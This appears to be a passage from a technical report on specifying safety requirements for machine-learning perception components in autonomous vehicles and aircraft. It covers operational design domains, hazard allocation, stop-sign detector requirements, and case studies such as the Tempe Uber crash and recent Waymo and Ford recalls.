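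EASA also wants the ODD to give the distribution of each attribute, meaning how often each value occurs. Without it, a dataset could cover the whole range of turning rates but consist almost entirely of aircraft flying straight. Werner and colleagues could give the distribution only for attributes with a single fixed value, because the rest depended on data they had not yet collected. They also say they had only partly identified the end users and their goals.

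Their ODD is still far more informative than an earlier one for the same type of system, which lists six numerical ranges but doesn't specify an aircraft type. A developer could train the model on helicopters and still comply with the earlier ODD.

### Scenarios and data

For road vehicles, engineers often describe the conditions through scenarios. A scenario combines the surroundings with what the vehicle has to do in them, such as turning left while a cyclist comes out from behind a bus. This suits tests of a whole car, but the number of combinations grows quickly. In HORIBA MIRA's example, a scenario with 20 parameters, each tested at 10 levels, would require 10²⁰ tests. At a million simulated tests a second, they would take about three million years. Test teams can therefore run only a sample, and with each parameter they add to the ODD, a sample of the same size covers a smaller share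 of the combinations.

Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, start from the data instead. They treat the ODD as a region with one dimension for each parameter, and classify each input by where it lies. Nominal data lie inside the region and outliers lie outside it. An edge case has one parameter at its limit, and a corner case has several.

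One example is a component used during take-off, at speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet. There is too little data on take-offs below sea level to train a model, so the model is restricted to altitudes at or above sea level. The component still has to handle the lower airfields, for instance by passing those inputs to a conventional function. The model's operational design domain (ODD) is therefore smaller than the component's, and a team that wrote only one ODD could easily overlook the altitudes the model doesn't cover.

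The approach also draws attention to wrong inputs that look normal. If a scaling error turns an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000, the false value falls inside the region, so a check on the permitted range would miss it and the model would accept it. Kaakai and colleagues call this an "inlier" and suggest comparing the value with one from a different kind of source.

The data-centred description is more useful for deciding what to collect, especially when a component handles each input separately. It is less useful for describing events that unfold over time, which Werner and colleagues acknowledge their table of attributes cannot express. For the runway-sign detector, it matters a great deal whether something hides a sign for one image or for seven in a row, so a component of that kind needs both descriptions.

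### Designed for one place, used in another

An operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions the designers intended the system to operate in, which may differ from those where it is deployed. HORIBA MIRA therefore proposes a second description, the target operating domain (TOD), of the actual route or area of deployment.

In the report's example, the designers of a vehicle allow for roundabouts with a radius of 4 to 25 metres. One town has roundabouts of 4 to 15 metres, so the larger ones don't matter there. If a survey of the route then finds a roundabout of 3.8 metres, either the operator has to change the route or the designers have to extend the ODD and show that the vehicle can handle it.

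Kaakai and colleagues point out that heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If an aircraft component is specified only up to that speed, and its designers did not mean to exclude cargo aircraft, the component will be used at speeds its specification does not cover.

HORIBA MIRA wants the TOD to name a specific location, and some of the testing to happen there. It would not approve a vehicle for Milton Keynes based on tests in Greenwich and Coventry, because a small difference in the road markings, or a steel drain cover that interferes with the radar, could change how the vehicle behaves. Similarly, train drivers in Britain already have to qualify for each route as well as each type of train.

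A significant minority of the companies and other groups consulted for the report thought that an ODD was enough, and some wanted to gain approval once and then deploy anywhere. HORIBA MIRA replied that this was unrealistic for the foreseeable future, partly because machines could not be relied on to adapt to new places as people do. That judgement was based on the technology of 2022, and better systems may weaken it. The report already allows a manufacturer to do less local testing if it has good evidence from similar places. The case for surveying the location seems stronger, since even a very capable vehicle may have a minimum turning circle.

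### Conditions that nobody listed

Werner and colleagues treat an operational domain as complete only if it includes every attribute that matters to safety in the planned use. Any attribute the engineers leave out is assumed to have no effect on the system, and they are supposed to validate that assumption. They can't do so fully in an open environment. They can test the effect of fog or volcanic ash once someone has thought of it, and more data can reveal a missing attribute, but neither tests nor data can prove that no attribute is missing.

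Kaakai and colleagues show how a missing parameter can go unnoticed. They define a take-off region using only altitude and Mach number, the ratio of the aircraft's speed to the speed of sound. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number on a hot day. A model trained without temperature may receive a value well inside its permitted range and give an answer that suits cooler conditions. Kaakai and colleagues call such inputs "novelty" data. A monitor that compares inputs with the operational design domain (ODD) will probably not detect them, because it checks only the parameters the designers listed.

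Because engineers can't prove that they have left nothing out, they try to make omissions less likely and less harmful. They work through the environment layer by layer, consult existing standards and datasets, and ask independent experts to review the list, as EASA expects. They also survey the site, though HORIBA MIRA warns that a summer survey will miss winter weather and clothing, which can change how a pedestrian looks to a camera.

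Other measures don't depend on knowing the cause of a problem. A check on the model's output can reject an impossible value and hand control to a simpler function. This check will miss a wrong answer that looks plausible, so engineers also need to study data collected in service. When they find an input that the ODD wrongly excludes or includes, they can add a parameter or change a range, then check whether the training data still matches the ODD.

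## How do system hazards become safety requirements on the component?

Once engineers have described a component and its conditions of use, they can work out what it must do to keep people safe. They identify the hazards of the whole system, trace each one back to wrong outputs of the component, and decide how much risk is acceptable. Then they divide the job of controlling that risk among the system's parts and write down the component's share.

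According to Hawkins and colleagues, the component's safety requirements need to control only the risk from its own identified contributions to system hazards. If the analysis overlooks a way the component can contribute to a hazard, no requirement will cover it.

### From hazards to wrong outputs

A hazard analysis starts with the car, not the network, because a worn brake can send the car through a junction just as a missed sign can. Engineers then ask which outputs of the detector could contribute to each hazard. For a stop-sign detector, the main errors are these:

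| Error in the output | What the car may do | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Missed: no report of a real sign | Enter the junction at speed | Collision with crossing traffic |
| False: a tree or advertising board reported as a sign | Stop for no visible reason | The car behind hits it or swerves to overtake |
| Misplaced: a real sign reported in the wrong position | Obey a sign meant for another road | Collision after a sudden stop on a motorway |
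| Mislabelled: a stop sign reported as a give-way sign | Slow down but not stop | Collision with crossing traffic |
| Late: a correct report that arrives too late | Brake too hard or overrun the line | Collision from behind or at the junction |

The first four come from Paterson and colleagues. Late outputs appear in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026), which analyses camera-based networks in highly automated cars. The paper gives late outputs the worst rating for controllability because no driver could take over in time. It rates false obstacles as easier to control because a driver may be able to recover. But the analysis includes Level 4 cars, which need no driver within their operating conditions, so the more lenient rating is hard to justify for them.

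Pavlitska and colleagues end with safety goals such as reliable detection in diverse and previously unseen situations. A supplier could not test a detector against that goal because it doesn't specify how reliable the detector must be or how early it must find an object. Both requirements depend on how much risk is acceptable.

### How much risk is acceptable?

Hawkins and colleagues suggest three sources for a risk acceptance criterion. Engineers can compare the new system with an existing one, use a published standard, or consult people who know the setting well, such as experts and users.

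*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists four principles that car makers use to justify a criterion. GAMAB, known by its French initials, requires the new system to be at least as good overall as the old one. "Positive risk balance" requires the system's safety benefits to outweigh the risks it adds. ALARP requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so that reducing it further would cost far more than it was worth. "Minimal endogenous mortality" allows a new technology to add very little to the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die.

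These principles can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a self-driving car halves collisions at junctions but occasionally stops on a motorway for no reason. It may pass the first two tests because it saves lives overall, but it would still fail ALARP if a cheap check against a map could prevent most of the needless stops.

A comparison with human drivers still requires choosing which drivers to use. Paterson and colleagues suggest a careful and competent driver, a higher standard than the average driver. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), 30% to 32% of US road deaths between 2020 and 2023 occurred in crashes involving alcohol impairment. A criterion based on average driving would therefore allow a machine to cause as many deaths as a population that includes drunk drivers.

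Paterson and colleagues propose turning a criterion into a figure for stop signs by setting a permissible number of misses per 1,000 miles and then considering how many signs the car will meet. They give neither number. Suppose, for illustration, that the car may miss one sign per million kilometres, a rate Abbaspour and colleagues use as an example for unwanted events in a different driving feature. If the car meets a stop sign every three kilometres, it may miss no more than about one sign in 333,000.

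### Dividing the burden

That limit applies to the whole car, and the detector may not have to meet it alone. Suppose the car also carries a map that shows 99 of every 100 stop signs. If the map and the detector fail independently, the detector can miss one sign in 3,330 and the car will still meet the limit.

However, the map and the detector may not fail independently. A temporary sign at roadworks is less likely to be on the map, and more likely to be dirty or crooked. If one sign in 1,000 is temporary, no temporary signs are on the map, and the detector misses 1% of them, the car will miss one sign in 100,000 from this cause alone, which is more than three times the limit.

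A backup can also make a different hazard worse. If either the map or the detector can stop the car, an outdated map will cause needless stops. If both must agree, needless stops become rarer, but the car runs a stop sign whenever either one misses it. Engineers must therefore repeat the division for each hazard. The same is true of a wildfire-alert system, which can miss a fire or report a false one.

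A fallback driver can also reduce the component's share, but engineers must then write requirements for the equipment and procedures that keep the driver attentive.

### The stop-sign requirements

Paterson and colleagues arrive at three requirements for the detector:

1. It must correctly report any stop sign on the car's planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
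2. The probability that it reports a stop sign on the route where there is none must be below 1% in each frame.
3. It must place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

They describe the factors behind these numbers but don't show the calculation. The assumptions in the following checks are illustrative and are not theirs.

The 80 metres should give the car room to stop comfortably, even at its top speed and on a bad road. If the car travels at speed v, takes time t to begin braking and then slows at a constant rate a, it needs a distance of

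d = v·t + v² / (2a)

With a delay of one second, 80 metres is enough up to these speeds:

| Assumed braking | Deceleration | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, on a dry road | 7 m/s² | 61 mph (98 km/h) |
| Hard, on a wet road | 5 m/s² | 53 mph (85 km/h) |
| Comfortable | 3 m/s² | 43 mph (69 km/h) |
| On packed snow | 2 m/s² | 36 mph (58 km/h) |

80 metres is ample in a town with a 30 mph limit. On a country road at 60 mph, it is enough only if the road is dry and the car brakes uncomfortably hard. The requirement is therefore safe only if the car's speed is also limited.

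At 36 mph, or 16 metres per second, a car covers 80 metres in five seconds if it doesn't slow down. At 30 frames a second, the detector processes 150 frames in that time and may miss the sign in seven of them. If those are the first seven frames, the car travels another 3.7 metres before the first detection. The delay does no harm on a dry road, but on packed snow the car would stop 3.7 metres past the line.

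This limit on the delay holds only if the 95% applies to each sign separately. If a tester pools the frames from many signs, the detector could pass while missing one sign in twenty completely. If the car meets a stop sign every three kilometres, it would then run one every 60 kilometres. The phrase "any stop sign" suggests that Paterson and colleagues mean each sign separately, but they could rule out pooling explicitly.

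Applying the 95% to each sign causes another problem. A parked bus may hide a sign until the car is 40 metres away. The requirement still covers that sign from 80 metres, so the detector would fail even though the camera could not see the sign. The engineers could limit the requirement to visible signs, but the car would then have to rely on the map or a lower speed to handle hidden ones.

The second requirement seems less strict given the number of frames the detector processes. At 30 frames a second, it processes 108,000 an hour. A false report in 1% of them would mean 1,080 an hour, or one every 3.3 seconds, and a car that braked for each one would be undriveable.

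The requirement is tolerable only because the decision component can wait for several detections before it acts. The following table compares three possible rules, assuming that errors in different frames are independent and that the detector only just meets the first two requirements:

| Rule for stopping | Needless stops | Real signs not confirmed in the first ten frames |
|---|---|---|
| One detection | 1,080 false triggers an hour | Almost none |
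| Five detections in the last ten frames | One in about 780 hours | One in about 363,000 |
| Six detections in the last ten frames | One in about 77,000 hours | One in about 15,700 |

The five-detection rule just meets the illustrative limit of one missed sign in 333,000. But under it, a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would make about 13 needless stops a day. The six-detection rule nearly eliminates those stops, but it confirms more signs late. Most of these would be confirmed within another frame or two, so the car would usually brake slightly late rather than miss the sign.

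Successive frames look almost the same, so their errors are not independent. If the detector mistakes an advertising board for a sign for three seconds, it produces 90 false reports in a row, and either counting rule will accept the board as a sign. Twelve such boards an hour would produce the same 1,080 false reports as before, but now the car would stop twelve times. A limit on confirmed false signs per hour would correspond more closely to the hazard. To make that a requirement on the component, the engineers would have to put the confirmation step inside its boundary, as Pai does for the runway signs.

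A camera alone may not be able to meet the 1.2-metre limit. If its image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, a stop sign 75 centimetres wide is about 16 pixels across at 80 metres. If the software estimates distance from the sign's apparent width, a one-pixel error changes the estimate by about five metres. The error falls to 1.2 metres only when the car is within about 39 metres of the sign. The car may therefore need a laser scanner or a map to locate distant signs, and the engineers would have to assign part of the position requirement to those components.

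None of the three requirements sets a time limit for delivering a result. A car at 36 mph travels four metres during a processing delay of a quarter of a second, slightly more than it travels if the first seven frames are missed. So the team should add a fourth requirement to cover late outputs before it turns the set into targets for a model.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software interpreted her:

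| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
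| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Every time the label changed, the software stopped using its record of where the object had been. It then relied on a typical goal for the new label, such as following the lane for a vehicle. The software assigned no such goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Fortune (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

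That omission was only part of the problem. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk if it kept recognising the person as a pedestrian and could measure their movement. But it never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian, and it kept losing the evidence that she was moving towards the car's lane because its label for her kept changing.

The sensors detected her early enough for the car to stop. When the software first predicted that she would move along the next lane, the car was 74 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 45 mph. At 7 m/s², the hardest braking the software allowed, it needed about 29 metres to stop, plus 20 metres for each second of delay. The software should have been required to track anything moving towards the car's path, whatever its label, and to keep the tracking record when the label changed. A requirement to detect objects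 in 95% of frames would not have addressed the failure.

Uber later changed the software to keep the record. According to Fortune, the company told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

The design also dealt badly with false alarms. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The pause was meant to let the software check the hazard or the operator take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

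That left the operator as the main safeguard. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars, and Volvo's emergency braking was switched off while Uber's system was driving. The company could review recordings of its operators but rarely did. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor.

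### Recent investigations and recalls

Ford knew about a similar gap and relied on the driver to cover it. Its BlueCruise system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. According to *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), an investigation summary from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Ford designed its cruise control to ignore stationary objects when the car approaches at 62 mph or more, because false detections are more likely at long distances. The NTSB's 2026 report gives the threshold as 65 mph and adds that the owner's manual did not specifically mention this limit, even though hands-free driving was available up to 80 mph.

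In early 2024, two Ford cars in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, and three people died. Neither the cars nor their drivers braked. The NTSB found that one driver was distracted by the car's screen and that the other was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone. Ford's camera system was meant to keep drivers attentive, but a brief glance at the road reset its timer.

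Ford's exclusion was deliberate, unlike Uber's failure to consider jaywalkers. It avoided dangerous braking for signs and bridges, but at high speed it made the driver solely responsible for noticing a stopped car. This could work only if drivers knew about the limit and kept watching the road.

A 2026 recall by Waymo is closer to the Tempe case, because the car again detected something but did not respond adequately. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in April. It detected water that it might be unable to cross, slowed down and drove on. Better detection would not have helped if the car still had no rule to stop. The report gives no cause, so it is unclear whether Waymo had overlooked this situation or had judged slowing down sufficient. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars off faster roads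 when and where the risk of flooding was high.

Two sensible requirements can conflict. Waymo's cars must stay stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, and must also avoid blocking buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a software release in August 2025 that changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. The software in some cars then classified them as blocking a bus or another priority vehicle, and they drove past a school bus that was still showing its lights or stop arm. The features that made cars move out of the way had not caused this behaviour before the release. Engineers therefore need to decide which requirement takes priority, and recheck that decision when they change another component.

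A similar conflict contributed to another recall. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones because they failed to recognise the zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

### Perception modules classed as "not safety-relevant"

Some components never receive proper safety requirements because an early classification suggests that they don't need any. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazardous event by its severity (S), exposure (E, how often the situation arises) and controllability (C, how easily people can control it). The combined rating gives a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest. The lowest-risk combinations instead receive "QM" (quality management), which means ordinary quality control is enough.

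For injuries that are severe but probably survivable (S2), the ratings are:

| Exposure | Simply controllable (C1) | Normally controllable (C2) | Hard to control (C3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low (E1) | QM | QM | QM |
| Low (E2) | QM | QM | A |
| Medium (E3) | QM | A | B |
| High (E4) | A | B | C |

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm argue that people wrongly take QM to mean a component cannot be dangerous. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a perception network can misread a scene when nothing has broken. ISO 21448 covers hazards of that kind.

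Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a hands-off driving feature for motorways. A perception module mistakes a nearby road for the motorway, and the car offers to take over the steering. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. They rate it S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, which gives QM, on the grounds that the driver is responsible for using the feature only where it is safe. For the same severity and controllability, ISO 21448 requires further assessment of the remaining risk.

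The table also shows that the QM rating is fragile. If drivers often use roads beside motorways, exposure rises to E3 and the rating becomes A. The rating also becomes A at E2 if a driver with both hands off the wheel would find the error hard to control. An optimistic assumption about the driver can therefore remove a perception module from the stricter analysis.

The example is constructed, and Abbaspour and colleagues assume that its remaining risk is too high. It doesn't show how often companies make this mistake, or that a QM rating has caused an accident. But it is a good argument for analysing perception errors even when ISO 26262 assigns no special safety level. The Ford crashes support the same conclusion, whatever rating Ford gave its components, because the drivers were not reliable safeguards even though they were legally responsible.

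Abbaspour and colleagues then write requirements for the module that checks whether the car is on a permitted road. The module must be right at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. If it produces five results a second, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors. Having both limits therefore makes sense only if the second counts sustained errors rather than individual wrong results.

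At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours amounts to one every 1,000 kilometres, whereas the example target allows only one unwanted event per million kilometres. The car's other safeguards and the driver would therefore have to prevent harm in 999 of every 1,000 cases, even though the car has just signalled that the driver can let go of the wheel.

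## Why set the requirements independently of the machine-learning technology?

The Qualcomm engineers required their road-checking module to be right 99% of the time. That classifier score gives little idea of how often the car will offer to drive on the wrong road. To avoid this problem, AMLAS leaves such scores to its second stage. In the first stage, the requirement that engineers allocate to a component must be "independent of any ML technology or metric". Hawkins and colleagues want it to express what the component must do for the system to be safe, whatever technology the developers later use.

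### Three kinds of independence

The rule covers the metric, the type of model, and the decision to use machine learning at all.

A metric can hide the difference between two hazards. The F1 score, for example, combines recall with precision, the share of reported signs that are real. Suppose one stop-sign detector never reports a false sign but misses almost one real sign in ten. Another finds every sign, but almost one in ten of its reports is false. Both have an F1 score of 0.95, but a car using the first would run stop signs, while a car using the second would brake for no reason.

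A requirement can also depend on the type of model even if it avoids metrics. For example, a requirement to accept only detections with a confidence score above 0.8 works only with models that produce such scores, and 0.8 from one network may not mean the same as 0.8 from another. It would be better to limit how often the component may report a sign that isn't there.

Requirements can be independent even of the decision to use machine learning. A radio receiver that picked up a signal from each sign could satisfy "the component must find signs in snow", but only a learned component can satisfy "the training data must include signs in snow".

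The wording of AMLAS covers all three, but its procedure is less neutral. The first stage takes a description of the "ML component" as an input, so by then somebody has usually chosen machine learning. Paterson and colleagues partly address this by asking for a functional description that would fit any component in the same role. This keeps the wording of the requirement neutral, but a team that wants a real choice of technology has to write the requirement before choosing.

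### Why the rule exists

A pedestrian is in the same danger whether a neural network, a radar or a human lookout fails to notice her. The tolerable rate of such failures therefore depends on the car and the street, not on how the engineers built the detector. Pamela Zave, who developed an influential theory of requirements with Michael Jackson in the 1990s, writes that "the environment is not the most important thing--it is the only thing", making the same point about requirements in general.

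The rule also stops developers from setting a requirement to match whatever performance they achieve. Suppose a team trains a detector, finds that it catches 97% of signs, and writes 97% into the requirement. The detector will pass, but the test only confirms what the team had already measured. A detector that caught 60% of signs would also pass a requirement set this way.

A technology-neutral requirement lets engineers compare machine learning with other designs. *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde's account of Jackson's work, describes a car with an automatic handbrake. The driver could release the brake by pressing a button or speaking a command, or the car could infer that the driver wants to leave. If the requirement is that the brake must release when the driver wants to start, engineers can consider the button, which is probably the easiest option to verify. A requirement that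 sets a maximum error rate for recognising words would exclude it.

Developers often replace models, but a limit on how many stop signs the car may run remains valid when they do. The team has to test the new model against that limit but doesn't have to reconsider the limit.

### Domain, specification and requirement

Zave and Jackson's theory gives the argument a more exact form:

D, S ⊨ R

R is the requirement, what people want to be true in the world. S is the specification, what the machine must do at its boundary with the world. D is the set of domain assumptions, what the engineers take to be true of the world whatever the machine does. The symbol ⊨ means "entails", so if D and S both hold, R must hold too.

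Van Lamsweerde applies this to the handbrake. In simplified form, his example is:

- R: the handbrake releases when, and only when, the driver wants to start.
- S: the controller releases the brake when, and only when, its sensor shows that the engine is speeding up.
- D: the sensor is accurate, the brake obeys the controller, and the engine speeds up only when a driver who wants to start presses the accelerator.

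The logic is correct, but D is false. The engine also speeds up when the air conditioning comes on, so on a hot day the brake may release when the driver wants to stay put, even though the software meets its specification. Van Lamsweerde suggests that a similar mistake may have led to an Airbus A320's serious landing incident in Warsaw. The braking logic may have assumed that an aircraft's wheels turn whenever it is moving along the runway, which is untrue when the tyres slide on a film of water.

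For the stop sign, R is that the car stops before the line, and S includes the requirement that the detector report the sign from 80 metres. D includes assumptions about the car's top speed and its grip on the road. If the car is travelling at 60 mph on packed snow, D is false and the car will not stop before the line, even with a perfect detector.

In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) explain why the formula is harder to apply to machine learning. Developers know S only in part, because the model learns its behaviour from data, and some of D is hidden in the same data. If nearly all the people in the training images are adults, the developers have in effect assumed that pedestrians are tall. Bennaceur and colleagues looked for such assumptions in an automatic braking system by varying the pedestrians and the weather in a simulator. The car failed to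 brake properly in some scenes with small children, with people crossing from left to right, and with bad weather.

Engineers can also chain these arguments. For the designers of the whole car, the detector's allocated requirement is part of S. For the detector's developers, it is R, and they need their own S (what the model must achieve) and D (what they assume about the images it receives). If they replace the network with a radar, they have to rewrite their own argument. The argument for the whole car can stay the same, but only if the allocated requirement doesn't refer to the network.

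Van Lamsweerde warns that these arguments become much more complicated when a requirement needs to hold only in a certain percentage of cases, and that engineers have few methods for handling that. Nearly every requirement on a learned component is of this kind. For such requirements, "entails" has to mean something like "makes sufficiently likely", and engineers need statistics as well as logic.

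### When nobody can write a full specification

Neural networks don't need an explicit specification. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) describes this as an advantage, but also as a source of misalignment between what people intend and what they specify. It is a problem for safety standards such as ISO 26262, which, according to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), assumes that engineers can specify a component's safety requirements completely. Rules can only partly define a human category such as "pedestrian", and people need examples as well as rules to learn it.

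People who label the examples don't always give the same example the same label twice. The survey *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) cites an experiment in which people labeled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, only 81% of their second labels matched their first.

Hawkins and colleagues call the difference between what people implicitly want from a component and what its explicit requirements state the "semantic gap". A developer can't rely on the model to learn an unwritten rule about the situations that matter most, because accidents are rare and the data may contain few of those situations. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that many developers still like to leave requirements implicit in the data.

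A technology-neutral requirement can be useful even if a complete specification is impossible. Engineers can't describe every arrangement of pixels that shows a pedestrian, but they can state how many pedestrians the component may miss and from what distance it must find them. A tester can check this by asking people to point out the pedestrians in each picture.

People will still disagree about some cases, such as a person pushing a bicycle or a child in a toy car. A partial specification can settle the cases that matter for safety. It might require the component to report anything moving towards the car's path, whatever it is, or state that a person cannot move ten metres between two frames. Shahbeigi and Hawkins favour partial specifications, backed by monitoring in service, but concede that it is hard to define how much specification is enough.

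Finding the requirements is part of the difficulty. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes them as scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unwritten expectations. It proposes that large AI models draft candidate requirements, which formal checks and human reviewers would then validate. This could save much work and reveal forgotten cases, but people would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

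Engineers also have to decide earlier than before what the requirement means. Society can tell a human driver to take care and leave the interpretation to the driver, who is accountable for it. Hawkins and colleagues note that when a machine takes over the judgement, experts and developers have to interpret such standards at the design stage. The choice of machine learning therefore affects how precisely engineers must write the requirement, even if the danger on the street hasn't changed.

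### Human perception as a reference

One way to narrow the gap is to use human eyesight as the standard. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that a change to an image shouldn't affect the machine's decisions if it doesn't affect people's.

To find out which changes people tolerate, the researchers showed about 2,000 participants pictures for a fifth of a second each and asked whether there was a car. Some pictures were originals, and others had been altered in one of eight ways, such as adding frost or blur. The researchers rated each alteration from 0 to 1 by how much it visibly degraded the picture to the human eye. With frost, people stayed about as accurate as on the originals up to a rating of 0.84. The model's accuracy must therefore not fall when frost alters a picture by up to 0.84.

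Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. The tests also ranked some models differently from existing benchmarks, which contain a disproportionate number of mild alterations. One model came first among seven in a benchmark for compressed images but fifth when the researchers tested its accuracy over the range that people tolerate.

The method fits the independence rule well in that it doesn't refer to how a model works. But people determine only the range of alterations. The accuracy a model must maintain is its own accuracy on the original images, which has odd results. One classifier failed even though it was right on 99.70% of the originals and 99.59% of those with added noise. In a small example that Hu and colleagues use to explain the requirement, a model passes because it recognises a third of the pictures in both cases, one of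 three originals and two of six brightened ones.

Engineers therefore need to combine the human range with a minimum accuracy from the hazard analysis. They also have to measure the range again for different kinds of image. For frost, the range ended at 0.84 in one set of photographs but at 0.61 in another with much lower resolution.

Human eyesight can also be too low a standard. In fog too thick for anyone to see a pedestrian, the method places no demand on the component, even though a radar might detect her and a collision would hurt her just as badly.

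### What is feasible

Developers can rarely predict how accurate a model will become. According to a survey quoted by Vogelsang and Borg (2019) in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, this makes it difficult to agree on requirements with customers at the start of a project. A team that sets the required accuracy first may spend a year trying to reach an impossible target.

This is a good reason to build prototypes early, but not to base the requirement on how they perform. An experiment can show that a camera alone will miss too many signs, but not that missing them is acceptable. If the component can't meet the requirement, the engineers can add a sensor, lower the car's speed or give up on machine learning.

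Some risk criteria, however, depend on what is feasible. Engineers who use ALARP, the "reasonably practicable" test, must know what the available technology can do and what it costs. This weakens the claim that tolerable risk has nothing to do with technology. But they compare against every practicable design rather than the one model the team trained. When a better detector becomes affordable, the requirement becomes stricter under ALARP, even if the old model still passes its tests.

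### Architecture and frames

The allocated requirement also depends on the design of the rest of the system. For example, the stop-sign detector could be allowed to miss more signs once the car had a map.

The allocation can still be independent of the technology inside the component's boundary, which is all the rule requires. The two are not fully separate, since a team may add the map because it knows that cameras perform poorly on dirty signs. But once the map is there, the detector's share would be the same for a network as for any other device with the same pattern of failures. So if a new type of detector tends to miss the same signs as the map, the engineers have to repeat the allocation.

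The wording of the stop-sign requirements is harder to defend. Paterson and colleagues require a correct report in 95% of frames, which presupposes a camera, since a radio receiver or a human lookout has no frames. The requirement doesn't presuppose a neural network, because a conventional vision program could meet it. However, the percentage is very close to the machine-learning metric recall, though the requirement doesn't use that term.

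A more technology-neutral version might be that the component must report a stop sign by the time the car is 76 metres away, and may fail to do so for no more than one sign in 3,330. These figures follow from the earlier illustrations. A radio receiver could meet this requirement. However, the component would then have to produce one answer per sign instead of one per frame, so the confirmation step would have to move inside the component's boundary.

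If the team keeps the narrower boundary, stating the requirement in frames does little harm, as long as the technology-neutral requirement is also recorded above it. Someone who wants to replace the camera can then go back to the number of signs the car may miss. If the documents contain only "95% of frames", the next team cannot tell what the figure was for.

### Hazards that come with the technology

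Some dangers exist only because the engineers chose machine learning. Uber's software repeatedly reclassified Elaine Herzberg's bicycle within five seconds, which a human lookout would not have done. An attacker could also alter a neural network's weights, a risk that a software engineer mentions in a 2026 study of the car industry. Requirements written before the choice of technology are unlikely to cover either problem.

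Hawkins and colleagues accept this and insist that safety assessment "is not a mere top-down process". After the team has chosen a model, it analyses the model's outputs in detail and reports any new failure modes to the engineers who assess the whole system. Those engineers may have to rate a hazard as more serious. The team also records assumptions it had not noticed making, for example that the camera is always available. These can become additional requirements, which some industries call "derived" safety requirements.

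The set will therefore contain some requirements that make sense only for a learned component. This limits the rule, but the team can manage the problem by keeping the derived requirements separate and linking each one to a hazard. For example, "The car must keep its record of an object's movement when the label changes" is linked to the hazard of hitting someone in the road. If the team later replaces the classifier with a sensor that doesn't label objects, it can drop that requirement but must keep the limit on collisions.

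### How teams set requirements in practice

Vogelsang and Borg interviewed four data scientists in 2019, two in research and two in industry. One, who had more than 20 years' experience and worked for a mobility company, treated a model's predictive power as a functional requirement but said that customers did not understand the performance measures. Another explained that accuracy can easily mislead, because if 10% of the entries in a dataset are wrong, a program that never reports an error is 90% accurate.

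Vogelsang and Borg found that data scientists made most of the decisions, including how to measure success. That is risky for a safety requirement, because the people who must meet the target also choose it. Their four interviews can't show how common this was, and the two industrial interviewees worked on user experience and credit, not safety. A larger international survey, *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2023), also found that project leaders and data scientists did most of the work on requirements. They most often recorded the requirements in interactive notebooks, which mix code with results and comments.

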